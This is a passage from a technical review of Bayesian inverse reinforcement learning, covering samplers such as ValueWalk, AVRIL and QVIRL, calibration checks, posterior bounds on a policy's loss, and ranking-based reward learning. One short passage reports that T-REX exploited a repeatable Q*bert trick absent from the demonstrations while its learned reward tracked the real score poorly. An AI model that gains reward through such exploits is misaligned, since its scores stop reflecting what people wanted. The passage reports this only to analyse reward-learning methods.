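2. Put Q into the softmax formula to get the likelihood of the demonstrations.
3. Compute the rewards from Q and look up their prior density.
4. Multiply by the determinant of I − γP, where P holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs when the agent always takes the best action.
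5. Accept or reject Q and its rewards together.

The determinant is there because equal volumes of action-value space do not correspond to equal volumes of reward space, though Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice. They prove that, in finite environments, the sampled rewards form a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the reward posterior. In continuous environments, ValueWalk samples the weights of a neural network and evaluates the prior at a limited set of points, so its samples only approximate the posterior.

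The calculation is simple enough that a computer can also differentiate it, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method uses the slope of the log-posterior to propose points that are far away but still probable, whereas PolicyWalk takes small random steps. The table gives the seconds of computing needed per effective sample, which is the equivalent of one independent draw.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
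|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues also compared the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, and found no significant difference in the distribution of any of the nine rewards. Some of these distributions were strongly skewed, and some rewards were tightly correlated. For instance, the goal square could have a negative reward only if other squares did too, which would mean the expert was going there to escape them.

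ValueWalk is still slow. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar had proposed three years earlier, took 1 to 5 minutes.

### Why AVRIL is fast and overconfident

AVRIL uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters until the distribution q is as close as possible to the posterior p. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, explain that this measure doesn't penalise q enough for having tails that are too light. If q has almost no probability in a region where p still has some, draws from q hardly ever land there,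 so the average barely changes. They add that the final value of the training objective can't be used to detect a bad fit, because its scale can't be interpreted.

AVRIL has a second source of overconfidence. It trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state, and the other gives a single estimate Q_θ of the action values. The training objective adds up the following over the observed transitions:

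log P(a | s, Q_θ) − KL(q(R), prior) + λ log q( Q_θ(s, a) − γQ_θ(s′, a′) )

The first term is higher when the person's actions are predicted well, and the middle term keeps the reward distribution near the prior. The last term links the networks. Q_θ(s, a) − γQ_θ(s′, a′) is the reward that the action values imply for the transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′), and the objective is higher if this reward is probable under q. The parameter λ sets the weight of this last term.

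AVRIL doesn't solve a planning problem and needs only recorded trajectories, which matters in medicine, where it isn't acceptable to test a half-trained policy on patients. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on intensive-care records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and when they would give antibiotics, and it was the most accurate of the methods they compared. But accurate predictions of actions are little evidence that the reward distribution is right. For the distribution itself, they show a heat map of one grid world, in which uncertainty was greater where the expert had not been.

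They call their own shortcut "theoretically suspect", because a set of action values belongs to one reward function and can't represent a whole distribution of them. A small calculation shows what this does to the variance. Suppose the prior for a reward is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the action values imply a reward of 0 for some transition. With the mean of q at 0, the terms in the objective that depend on its variance v are

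½(1 − λ) log v − ½v

and they are largest at v = 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1, the variance is 0.9, almost the same as before seeing any data. As λ approaches 1, the variance shrinks to nothing. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula at all, although it should be the main thing that determines how uncertain the analyst is. (Demonstrations can change v by changing the implied reward, but more of the same evidence has no effect.)

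A later paper from the ValueWalk group, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this sensitivity in practice. On a nine-square grid with λ = 0.2, AVRIL gave standard deviations below 0.2 for five of the rewards, where the correct values were between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, eight of the nine standard deviations were below 0.001. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL's distribution was essentially the prior. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ.

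AVRIL saves time by keeping a single set of action values, so it discards the uncertainty about what the person was planning.

### QVIRL's distribution over action values

QVIRL, which the same paper introduced in August 2026, is also variational but puts the distribution on the action values. For each action in each state, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Action values with similar embeddings are highly correlated. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over all the action values, which the one-line formula turns into a distribution over rewards.

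The correlations matter because the person's choices depend only on differences between action values. The data can therefore narrow down these differences while leaving the overall level of the values very uncertain. A method that treats the values as independent can't represent this.

QVIRL's speed depends on two further approximations. The formula contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL takes the maximum of two at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, a technique from 1961. It also averages the softmax over uncertain action values. This average has no exact formula, so QVIRL approximates it. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core for everything except video games.

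### The test on 100 grid worlds

The QVIRL researchers generated 100 random 8-by-8 grid worlds. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and simulated five demonstrations of five steps each with β = 2. They then compared the two variational methods with 5,000 reference samples drawn with ValueWalk.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
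| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Average log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

AVRIL's intervals missed nearly half of the true rewards, even though the researchers had chosen the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids. A practitioner without a reference sampler could not have chosen λ this way.

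QVIRL's 90% coverage is weak evidence by itself that its posterior is right. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that a method can pass this kind of test by ignoring the data and returning the prior. The true rewards in QVIRL's test were drawn from the prior, so the prior's own 90% intervals would also have contained 90% of them. The prior's average log-density would have been about −2.52, barely worse than ValueWalk's, because the demonstrations visited at most 25 of the 64 squares and left most rewards almost as uncertain as before.

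The policies give better evidence that QVIRL learned something. The researchers computed two policies from each posterior, one maximising return under the mean reward and the other maximising the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of return. CVaR here is the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions in the posterior. They scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's samples, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100 under the true reward.

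| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

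QVIRL's mean-reward policy was nearly as good as ValueWalk's on average, but about 11 points worse in the worst 10% of cases. Optimising directly for those cases should have helped, but it raised QVIRL's score by only 0.7, well within the experiment's error, and lowered average return by 17 points. The researchers conclude that QVIRL's posterior is probably less accurate in the tail than in the middle.

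This is compatible with 90% coverage because the coverage test checks one square at a time, whereas a policy's return adds up the rewards of many squares. If the correlations between those rewards are slightly wrong, the tail of the return can be wrong even when the interval for each square is fine. The shape of the distribution matters too, because a symmetrical Gaussian can't reproduce a longer tail on one side. On the nine-square grid, many of the true reward distributions had a longer tail on the low side, which is the side that matters for a performance bound.

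The optimal policy scores poorly under the posterior because it goes through squares that the expert never visited. It does so because their rewards are good, but nobody could have known that from the demonstrations alone.

The width of a posterior can change what a cautious agent does. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can reach the goal through a square whose reward it doesn't know, or go around. Under the mean reward, cutting through is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2. If the agent assumes a reward two standard deviations below the mean, cutting through is worth 2.7, so it goes around. If the standard deviation were half as large, cutting through would be worth about 5.35 under the same rule, and the agent would cut through.

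### From grids to raw pixels

In a simulated spacecraft landing and a highway driving task, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, which caught up as they got more data. On the grids, QVIRL also worked almost as well as ValueWalk for choosing which demonstration to request next, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. Trained on 20 recorded games each of Pong and Space Invaders, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that produces a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740, which is within the margin of error of QVIRL's scores. AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658.

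These results show that QVIRL can play the games, but its coverage there is unknown because there was no reference posterior to compare it with. The log-likelihood of the expert's actions in new games was −2.09 for Pong and −5.19 for Space Invaders, much better than for the other methods. If these are averages per action, however, both are worse than the −1.79 expected from guessing at random among the games' six standard actions.

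Good coverage on small grids also might not carry over to continuous environments. On a grid, QVIRL can compare its distribution with the prior in every state, and Bayes' rule determines how much the prior counts relative to the demonstrations. In a continuous environment, it can compare them only at a sample of states, and the analyst has to set the prior's weight by hand. The width of the posterior then depends partly on that choice.

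### What simulated experts leave untested

The grid-world test was almost perfectly well-specified. The true rewards came from the prior that the methods used, the simulated expert followed the Boltzmann-rational choice model, and the methods knew the expert's β. An exact posterior must have 90% coverage under these conditions, so AVRIL's shortfall, at 52%, comes from its approximation. QVIRL's 90% coverage shows that its approximation is good for individual rewards, but because the expert was simulated, it doesn't show whether real people follow the Boltzmann model.

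(There was one small departure. The researchers made the 10% of squares with the highest rewards end the episode, which tells an observer something about those rewards that the methods' prior ignored. This might be why ValueWalk's coverage was 88.8%, about three standard errors below 90%.)

In the paper's one experiment with a wrong β, the researchers simulated experts at four levels of reliability and trained QVIRL on each with all four values of β. Assuming a slightly less reliable expert than the real one generally did less harm than assuming a more reliable one, and it gave the best results when there was only one demonstration. The researchers measured how much probability QVIRL gave to the best action, but not coverage.

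### Checks to run before using the samples

For a sampler such as PolicyWalk or ValueWalk, the basic check is to run several chains from very different starting points and see whether they agree. The usual statistic, R-hat, compares the spread of the pooled chains with the spread within each chain, and is close to 1 if the two match. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) show in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the traditional version can miss a chain with only a third of the variance of the others, as happens when a chain fails to explore the tails. Their improved, rank-based version detects this. They recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400.

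They also recommend a separate effective sample size for the tails, because estimates of the middle of a distribution can converge long before estimates of the tails. Even with 400 independent samples, only about 20 fall above the 95th percentile. Anyone computing a bound should apply these checks to the policy loss as well as to the individual rewards.

For variational methods, which have no chains to compare, Yao and colleagues suggest drawing samples from the approximation and dividing the prior times the likelihood by the approximation's density at each one. If a few of these ratios are enormous, the approximation gives too little probability to places where the posterior has plenty. They summarise the largest ratios in a number called k-hat and treat a value above 0.7 as a warning that the fit is unreliable. On a finite grid, this check would take little computation for QVIRL, since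 each draw of action values gives its reward in one step. AVRIL would require solving a planning problem for each sampled reward. The check can still miss a peak of the posterior that the approximation never reaches.

The most thorough check is to recover known rewards from simulated data. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

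1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from it with the assumed choice model.
3. Run the inference method and draw, say, 100 samples.
4. Count how many samples fall below the true value of the quantity of interest.

After many repetitions, all counts from 0 to 100 should be equally common. Too many counts near 0 and 100 mean the posterior is too narrow, and too many in the middle mean it is too wide. MCMC samples need thinning first, because correlated samples also produce extreme counts. Talts and colleagues used the procedure to show that a standard variational method gives a badly wrong posterior even for a simple linear regression.

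Recovering the true value once is weak evidence that the posterior is right, because an interval that is far too wide will always contain that value, and even a correct 90% interval misses it one time in ten. The test therefore has to be repeated, which is easier with fast methods. At 15 minutes a run, 100 repetitions take about a day on one processor core, compared with 79 days at 19 hours a run.

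Modrák and colleagues improve the procedure by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood of the simulated demonstrations. This makes it possible to detect a method that just returns the prior. For a performance bound, it makes sense to rank the evaluation policy's loss too. If the method is accurate, the true loss should exceed the posterior's 95th percentile of loss in about 5% of simulated cases.

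## Computing a bound on a policy's loss from posterior samples

Once the posterior samples have passed these checks, an analyst can use Brown and Niekum's procedure to bound the loss of any policy. In their simulated grid worlds, it gave a useful bound after one demonstration, while an earlier guarantee needed thousands. The procedure needs fewer demonstrations partly because it uses them more fully and partly because it assumes more about the demonstrator. The bound's confidence level doesn't account for the chance that those assumptions are wrong.

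### From sampled rewards to a bound

The reward is again a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), scaled so that

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_k| = 1

This convention, an L1 norm of 1, gives the loss a fixed scale and excludes only the reward that is zero everywhere. If every feature also lies between 0 and 1, the rewards of any two states differ by at most 1, so a policy's total loss is at most 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, this maximum is 10, and a bound above 10 is useless.

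Brown and Niekum modified PolicyWalk so that it never leaves this set of weights. For each pair of weights in turn, their sampler shifts 0.01 of absolute value from one to the other, changing a weight's sign if it passes through zero. The prior is uniform. The procedure is then:

1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the policy loss Z_i = max_π V_{R_i}(π) − V_{R_i}(π_eval).
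3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the loss at rank j, where j = ⌈ Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉.

Here α is the quantile of loss to be bounded, 1 − δ is the confidence level, z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the expression inside the brackets is 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8. This rounds up to 961, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss.

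The formula comes from counting. An independent sample falls below the true 95th percentile of loss with probability 0.95, so about 950 of the 1,000 samples should fall below it, with a standard deviation of 6.89. The 950th loss would be too low about half the time. Going up another 1.645 standard deviations makes it unlikely that the chosen loss is still below the true percentile. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the normal approximation with a binomial formula, which also gives rank 961. (Strictly, the 961st loss has a confidence of 94.0%, and it takes the 962nd to exceed 95%. The difference hardly matters.)

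Step 2 adds little computation. The value of the evaluation policy under any weights w is w·μ(π_eval), where μ(π_eval) is the policy's vector of feature expectations, and an analyst needs to compute this vector only once. The sampler already computes the optimal value for each reward to get the likelihood, so each loss takes one dot product and one subtraction. The sampling still requires the planning that makes PolicyWalk slow.

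### Two probabilities in one bound

The result is a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile of the policy's loss. The percentile level, α, is a posterior probability, so the loss is below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95 given the demonstrations, the prior, the reward class and β. The confidence level, 1 − δ, accounts only for the error from estimating that percentile with a finite number of samples.

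The earlier choice between A and B shows the difference. After three choices of A, the policy "always take A" has a loss of 0 with probability 0.953 and a loss of 1 otherwise, so the exact 95th percentile of its loss is 0. With 1,000 independent samples, about 953 of the losses are 0. The 961st smallest is usually 1, so the procedure returns a bound of 0 in only about one run in eight. With 100,000 samples, it returns 0 in about 98% of runs. The bounds differ only because of sampling error, since the evidence about the person is the same in both cases.

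If the prior is wrong, if β is too high, or if the reward class lacks a feature the person cares about, running the sampler longer only estimates the percentile of the wrong distribution more precisely.

A quantile does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. In the example, the 95th percentile of loss would still be 0 if the remaining 5% of the posterior gave a loss of 1,000 instead of 1. Brown and Niekum chose the value at risk because it is familiar and easy to compute, and they note that any other risk measure computed from samples could replace it.

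### Correlated samples

The counting argument requires independent samples, but successive steps of an MCMC walk are correlated. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th of the rest to reduce the correlation, which left 495 samples. Their bound on the 95th percentile is the 478th smallest loss, and their bound on the 99th is the 494th. The 99th-percentile bound therefore depends on the two or three sampled rewards that give the largest losses.

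Any correlation that remains between samples makes the stated confidence too high. If 1,000 samples contain only as much information about the percentile as 100 independent ones, the 961st loss exceeds the true 95th percentile with about 69% probability. A 95% confidence bound would be roughly the 986th loss.

Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, show how to estimate the error from the walk itself. They prove that, if the walk converges fast enough, the error of an estimated quantile is approximately normal with variance

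σ² / (n f²)

where n is the number of samples and f is the probability density at the quantile. Independent samples would give σ² = α(1 − α). Correlation adds twice the sum of the covariances between one sample falling below the quantile and each later sample doing so. The density f is usually small in the tail, which makes extreme quantiles harder to estimate.

One way to estimate σ² is to cut the walk into consecutive batches and compute the share of each batch's losses that fall below the estimated quantile. These shares vary more when the samples are strongly correlated than when they are independent. An analyst can also recompute the quantile in many overlapping blocks of the walk and measure the spread, which avoids estimating f. With either method, the analyst can then add 1.645 standard errors to the estimated percentile of loss. This corrects for slow movement around the posterior,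 but not for a peak the walk has missed entirely, because no batch contains samples from it.

### The worst-case bound from feature expectations

Brown and Niekum compared their method with the worst-case bound described earlier, which uses no posterior. If the demonstrator is optimal, the loss of the evaluation policy is

w·μ(π_demo) − w·μ(π_eval) = w·(μ(π_demo) − μ(π_eval))

By Hölder's inequality, this is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest absolute difference in any feature. The weights sum to 1, so

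loss ≤ max_i | μ_i(π_demo) − μ_i(π_eval) |

If the totals of three features differ by 0.2, 0.5 and 3, for example, the loss is at most 3. It reaches 3 only when the person cares about the third feature alone, and in the direction that counts against the policy. Abbeel and Ng had used the Euclidean length of the difference vector as the bound, which is never smaller than the largest difference and is 2.8 times as large when eight features differ equally.

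An analyst doesn't know μ(π_demo) and has to estimate it by averaging the feature totals of the demonstrated trajectories. Brown and Niekum put this average directly into the formula, so with only a few demonstrations, their worst-case bound is itself an estimate. The bound doesn't work with fragments of trajectories.

### The Hoeffding-style bound

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had already derived a guarantee that allows for this estimation error. They treat learning as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the feature weights. Given enough demonstrations, their algorithm finds a policy whose value is at least the demonstrator's minus ε, with probability 1 − δ.

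The required number follows from two standard steps. When features lie between −1 and 1, the discounted total of any feature along a trajectory lies within 1/(1 − γ) of zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of m independent totals differs from its expectation by η or more:

2 exp( −m η² (1 − γ)² / 2 )

There are k features, so the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

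m = 2 ln(2k/δ) / (η(1 − γ))²

*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) goes through the same two steps for features averaged over time rather than discounted. Syed and Schapire's theorem requires η to be ε/3, because other approximations in the algorithm also use up part of the allowed error. Brown and Niekum solved for ε to get a bound for a fixed number of demonstrations:

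ε = 3/(1 − γ) · √( (2/m) ln(2k/δ) )

This bound depends only on the number of features, the number of demonstrations, γ and δ, so it would be the same whether or not the demonstrations were informative.

### The comparison in 200 grid worlds

The test used random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain, each represented by one feature. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The simulated demonstrators were optimal, each demonstration lasted 100 steps, and Brown and Niekum set β to 100. For this comparison, the evaluation policy came from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which searches for a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator. The table gives averages over 200 grids.

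| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of loss | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99th percentile of loss | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Their figures for the older bound don't match their stated settings. With γ and δ both at 0.95, the formula gives a bound of 142.6 and roughly 23,146 demonstrations, but with their stated γ of 0.9 and δ of 0.05, it gives about 102 and 11,820. The posterior bound is still about 100 times tighter under the stated settings.

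A bound of 102 is useless in a task where no policy can lose more than 10. With eight features and δ = 0.05, Syed and Schapire's bound needs 104 demonstrations to drop below the largest possible loss, whatever the value of γ. Their theorem is useful for showing that the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but the bound is unlikely to be tight enough to certify a robot's policy after an afternoon of teaching.

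The posterior bound is tighter partly because it uses information that the older bound ignores. Each demonstration contains 100 choices, and the known transition probabilities make it possible to work out what the demonstrator gave up with each one. The high β also makes the bound much tighter. At β = 100, the modelled demonstrator is 148 times as likely to take the best action as one worth 0.05 less, so a single observed action almost rules out every reward under which it would have been a mistake of that size.

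Syed and Schapire's guarantee needs no prior and no β, and it holds however bad the demonstrator is, because it compares the policy with the demonstrator rather than with the best policy. It also allows for a true reward that is not a weighted sum of the features. If ε_R is the largest error, in any state, of the weighted sum that best fits the true reward, the bound grows by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε_R = 0.05, this adds 1.0, which is more than Brown and Niekum's entire bound after one demonstration. Nobody can measure ε_R without knowing the true reward, but an analyst can assume a limit for it and calculate how much it would add to the bound. The posterior bound has no such term because it assumes ε_R is zero.

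The grid-world test could not show whether that assumption matters, because the true rewards came from the class that the sampler searched. The uniform prior was also correct. The true reward therefore behaves like one more draw from the posterior, and its loss should fall at or below the 478th of 495 sorted losses in about 96% of trials, whatever the task. The observed 98% is within sampling error of that. This result is good evidence that the sampler and the formula work, but little evidence that the bound holds for people whose wishes depend on a ninth feature.

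### Policies with deliberate mistakes

Brown and Niekum also varied the evaluation policy by starting with the optimal policy for the true reward and replacing its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 states. With one demonstration, every bound except the one on the 99th percentile held less often as they added mistakes. With nine demonstrations, the bounds held more than 95% of the time even with mistakes in 64 states.

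The posterior bounds can fail here despite a correct prior because Brown and Niekum chose the policy's mistakes using the true reward, which made the policy worse under that reward than under a typical draw from the posterior. The argument that the true reward behaves like another draw applies only if whoever made the policy had no information about the reward beyond the demonstrations, as when the policy is learned from them.

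### Ranking three drivers

In a second test, Brown and Niekum used the bound to choose between existing policies. A simulated car drove faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and could leave the road on either side. The reward class had six features: one for each of the three lanes, one for each side off the road, and one for collisions. The only demonstration was 100 steps in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road.

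All three candidate policies avoided going off-road. "Right-safe" avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, "on-road" changed lanes at random without regard to other cars, and "nasty" tried to hit them. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | Bound on 95th percentile of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
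| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks right-safe, the only safe driver, last. A lane feature is active at every step, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted lane totals add up to about 10. The demonstrator divided its time among the lanes, whereas right-safe spent most of its time in the right lane, so their totals for that lane differ a lot. Collisions are rarer and produce smaller differences. The worst possible reward therefore strongly penalises driving on the right, even though nothing in the demonstration suggests such a preference.

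The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly because it gives such rewards little weight. A demonstrator who repeatedly changes lanes to avoid cars, and otherwise seems indifferent between lanes, probably dislikes collisions more than any particular lane. This test had no true reward, however, so it checks only the ranking, not whether the losses were below the bounds.

It also shows how easily an analyst can leave a feature out. The simulator tracks whether the car is tailgating, but tailgating is not one of the six reward features. Even if the demonstrator had cared about tailgating, every sampled reward would have given it zero weight, and tailgating would not have added to a policy's computed loss.

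### Changing a policy to lower its bound

The bound can also guide changes to a policy. Brown and Niekum built a small grid with white and red squares and a goal in the centre. A single demonstration from one starting square showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The robot also had to reach the goal from a second starting square.

They began with the policy that was optimal for the maximum-likelihood reward. At each step, they tried changing the action in each state, computed the effect on the 99th percentile of loss, and kept the change that lowered it most. They stopped when no single change helped. The original policy would cross red because the maximum-likelihood reward made red only slightly worse than white. The final policy avoided red because it might have been much worse.

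This kind of search can get stuck because improving a route may require changing several actions at once. It also weakens the bound's confidence level, because the counting argument holds only if the policy is chosen before the samples are drawn. The search instead picks a policy because it does well on these samples, and some of that performance will be luck. Drawing fresh samples for the final bound restores the confidence level, which takes more planning but no more demonstrations.

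### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Optimal demonstrators are rare outside simulations, so Brown and Niekum repeated the grid-world test with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. With β between 1 and 10, the bound on the 95th percentile of loss was highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. With β = 50, the bound was even tighter but often fell below the true loss.

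*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) explains why setting β too high is so harmful. When a person makes a choice worth Δ less than the best available, the likelihood of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ). When Δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.37 at β = 10 and 0.007 at β = 50. With four actions and one best action per state, a demonstrator who acts randomly 20% of the time makes about 15 mistakes in 100 steps. At β = 50, the sampler will favor almost any reward under which those mistakes look like good choices.

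No single β is right for this simulated demonstrator because its mistakes come from random actions, which are equally likely however much value they lose. Under the Boltzmann-rational choice model, people make large mistakes less often than small ones. The demonstrator picks the best of four actions 85% of the time. If each of the other three is worth 0.5 less, β = 5.7 reproduces that rate, but if each is worth 0.1 less, β must be 28.

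Brown and Niekum may have made matters worse by removing duplicate state-action pairs, which they did because frequent pairs could otherwise dominate the likelihood. If the demonstrator chose the right action eight times in a state and a particular wrong one twice, the likelihood then counts each action once, which gives the mistake more influence than its frequency justifies.

The normalisation also affects whether a wrong β matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a wrong β in the Boltzmann model doesn't change the ranking of policies when the analyst observes the demonstrator's whole policy. Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, so a β ten times too high makes the inferred reward ten times too small. With the L1 norm fixed at 1, the reward can't shrink, so the sampler has to account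 for the demonstrator's mistakes by changing the weights relative to one another, which changes the ranking.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β, because in their simulated grid worlds overestimating β increased the loss of the learned policy much more than underestimating it. A low β usually loosens a bound, as it did in Brown and Niekum's test, but it isn't always the cautious choice, because it keeps the posterior close to a prior that may be too optimistic. Suppose the prior gives a 99% probability that A is better than B, and a person who actually prefers B picks it ten times. With β = 0, the analyst ignores all ten choices, and the 95th percentile of loss for "always take A" remains 0, although the true loss is 1.

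It is better to measure β where possible. Ghosal and colleagues first gave their simulated people tasks with known rewards, collected five responses for each of four reward functions, and chose the β that best explained the responses. Inferring unknown rewards with this estimate worked about as well as with the true β. The estimate applies to the unknown rewards only if they are on the same scale as the known ones, which the L1 normalisation helps to ensure. When calibration isn't possible, an analyst can put a prior on β and sample it along with the weights, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did. The analyst can also compute the bound at several plausible values of β and use the largest bound.

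## Inferring and bounding from ranked demonstrations when planning is too costly

Computing Brown and Niekum's bound requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward function. In a video game that an agent plays from raw pixels, finding one such policy takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, so 100,000 samples would take over a century. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. The method learns from ranked demonstrations and solves no planning problems while sampling. It also replaces the engineer's list of features with features that a neural network has learned, which makes the assumptions behind its bounds much harder to check.

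### A likelihood without planning

Suppose a nurse watches two recordings of a robot's lift and says which is better. Let R(τ) be the total reward along a recorded trajectory τ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that the nurse ranks τ_j above τ_i is

P(τ_i ≺ τ_j | R) = exp(β R(τ_j)) / ( exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j)) )

This is the Boltzmann-rational choice model with two whole trajectories as the options. The likelihood of a set of comparisons is the product of these probabilities. Computing it only requires adding up the rewards along each recording, because the nurse is judging what happened rather than choosing an action for its future value. The normaliser in each probability has just two terms, whereas it is hard to compute when a person could have chosen any trajectory.

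*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) had already used this likelihood in T-REX, the predecessor of Bayesian REX. T-REX trains a neural network to maximize the probability of the observed ranking. The input was 12 recorded games by partly trained agents, ranked by score, which gives 66 pairs. That is very little data for a network, so T-REX cuts thousands of short snippets from the games and, when comparing two, labels the one from the higher-ranked game as better. Some of these labels are wrong because a higher-ranked game can still contain stretches of poor play.

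A ranking makes it possible to do better than the demonstrator. Inference from demonstrations alone favors rewards under which the demonstrator was nearly optimal. A ranking only requires that the reward increase from the worst demonstration to the best, so behavior better than the best demonstration can receive a higher reward still. Rankings also nearly rule out the reward that is zero everywhere, since it gives each comparison a probability of 1/2, and 66 correct comparisons a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

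T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221 points against 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q*bert it scored 32,346 against 800 by using a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations, even though its learned reward tracked the real score poorly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is accurate. T-REX also produces only one reward function, so it provides no estimate of how likely a policy is to do badly.

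### Freezing all but the last layer

Bayesian REX replaces the single reward function with a posterior, but only over the network's last layer of weights:

1. Train a network φ that turns each state into 64 numbers.
2. Freeze the network and define the reward as R(s) = w·φ(s), where the weight vector w has length 1.
3. For each demonstration, add up the features of all its states to get Φ_τ = Σ φ(s), and store the result.
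4. Run MCMC over w. At each step, add a small random vector to w, rescale the result to length 1, compute the likelihood from the stored sums, and accept or reject the proposal by the usual rule.

In the Atari games, a state is a stack of four consecutive frames with the score and the number of lives blacked out. Brown and colleagues worried that features trained on the ranking alone would overfit to 66 comparisons, so they trained the network on several tasks at once. Simple add-on networks used the 64 numbers produced by the main network to predict which action the player took between two states, what the features would be a few steps later, and how many steps separated two states. Another add-on network reconstructed the original frames. These tasks are self-supervised, meaning the recordings themselves contain the right answers. The last task, taken from T-REX, was to predict which of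 two snippets came from the better game.

The ranking task was essential in some games. With only the self-supervised tasks, the learned policies scored no more than 181 in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro, compared with up to 5,870 and 488 with all the tasks. With the ranking task alone, the best policy scored lower than with all the tasks in three games and higher in two. The 2019 version of the method, in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained its features on rankings alone. Its posterior ranked policies poorly in some games, and Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted.

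### One step of the sampler

Suppose there are only two features. One demonstration has feature sums (10, 2), another has (6, 7), and the person ranks the first below the second. The sampler is at w = (0.6, 0.8) and β is 1. The two returns are

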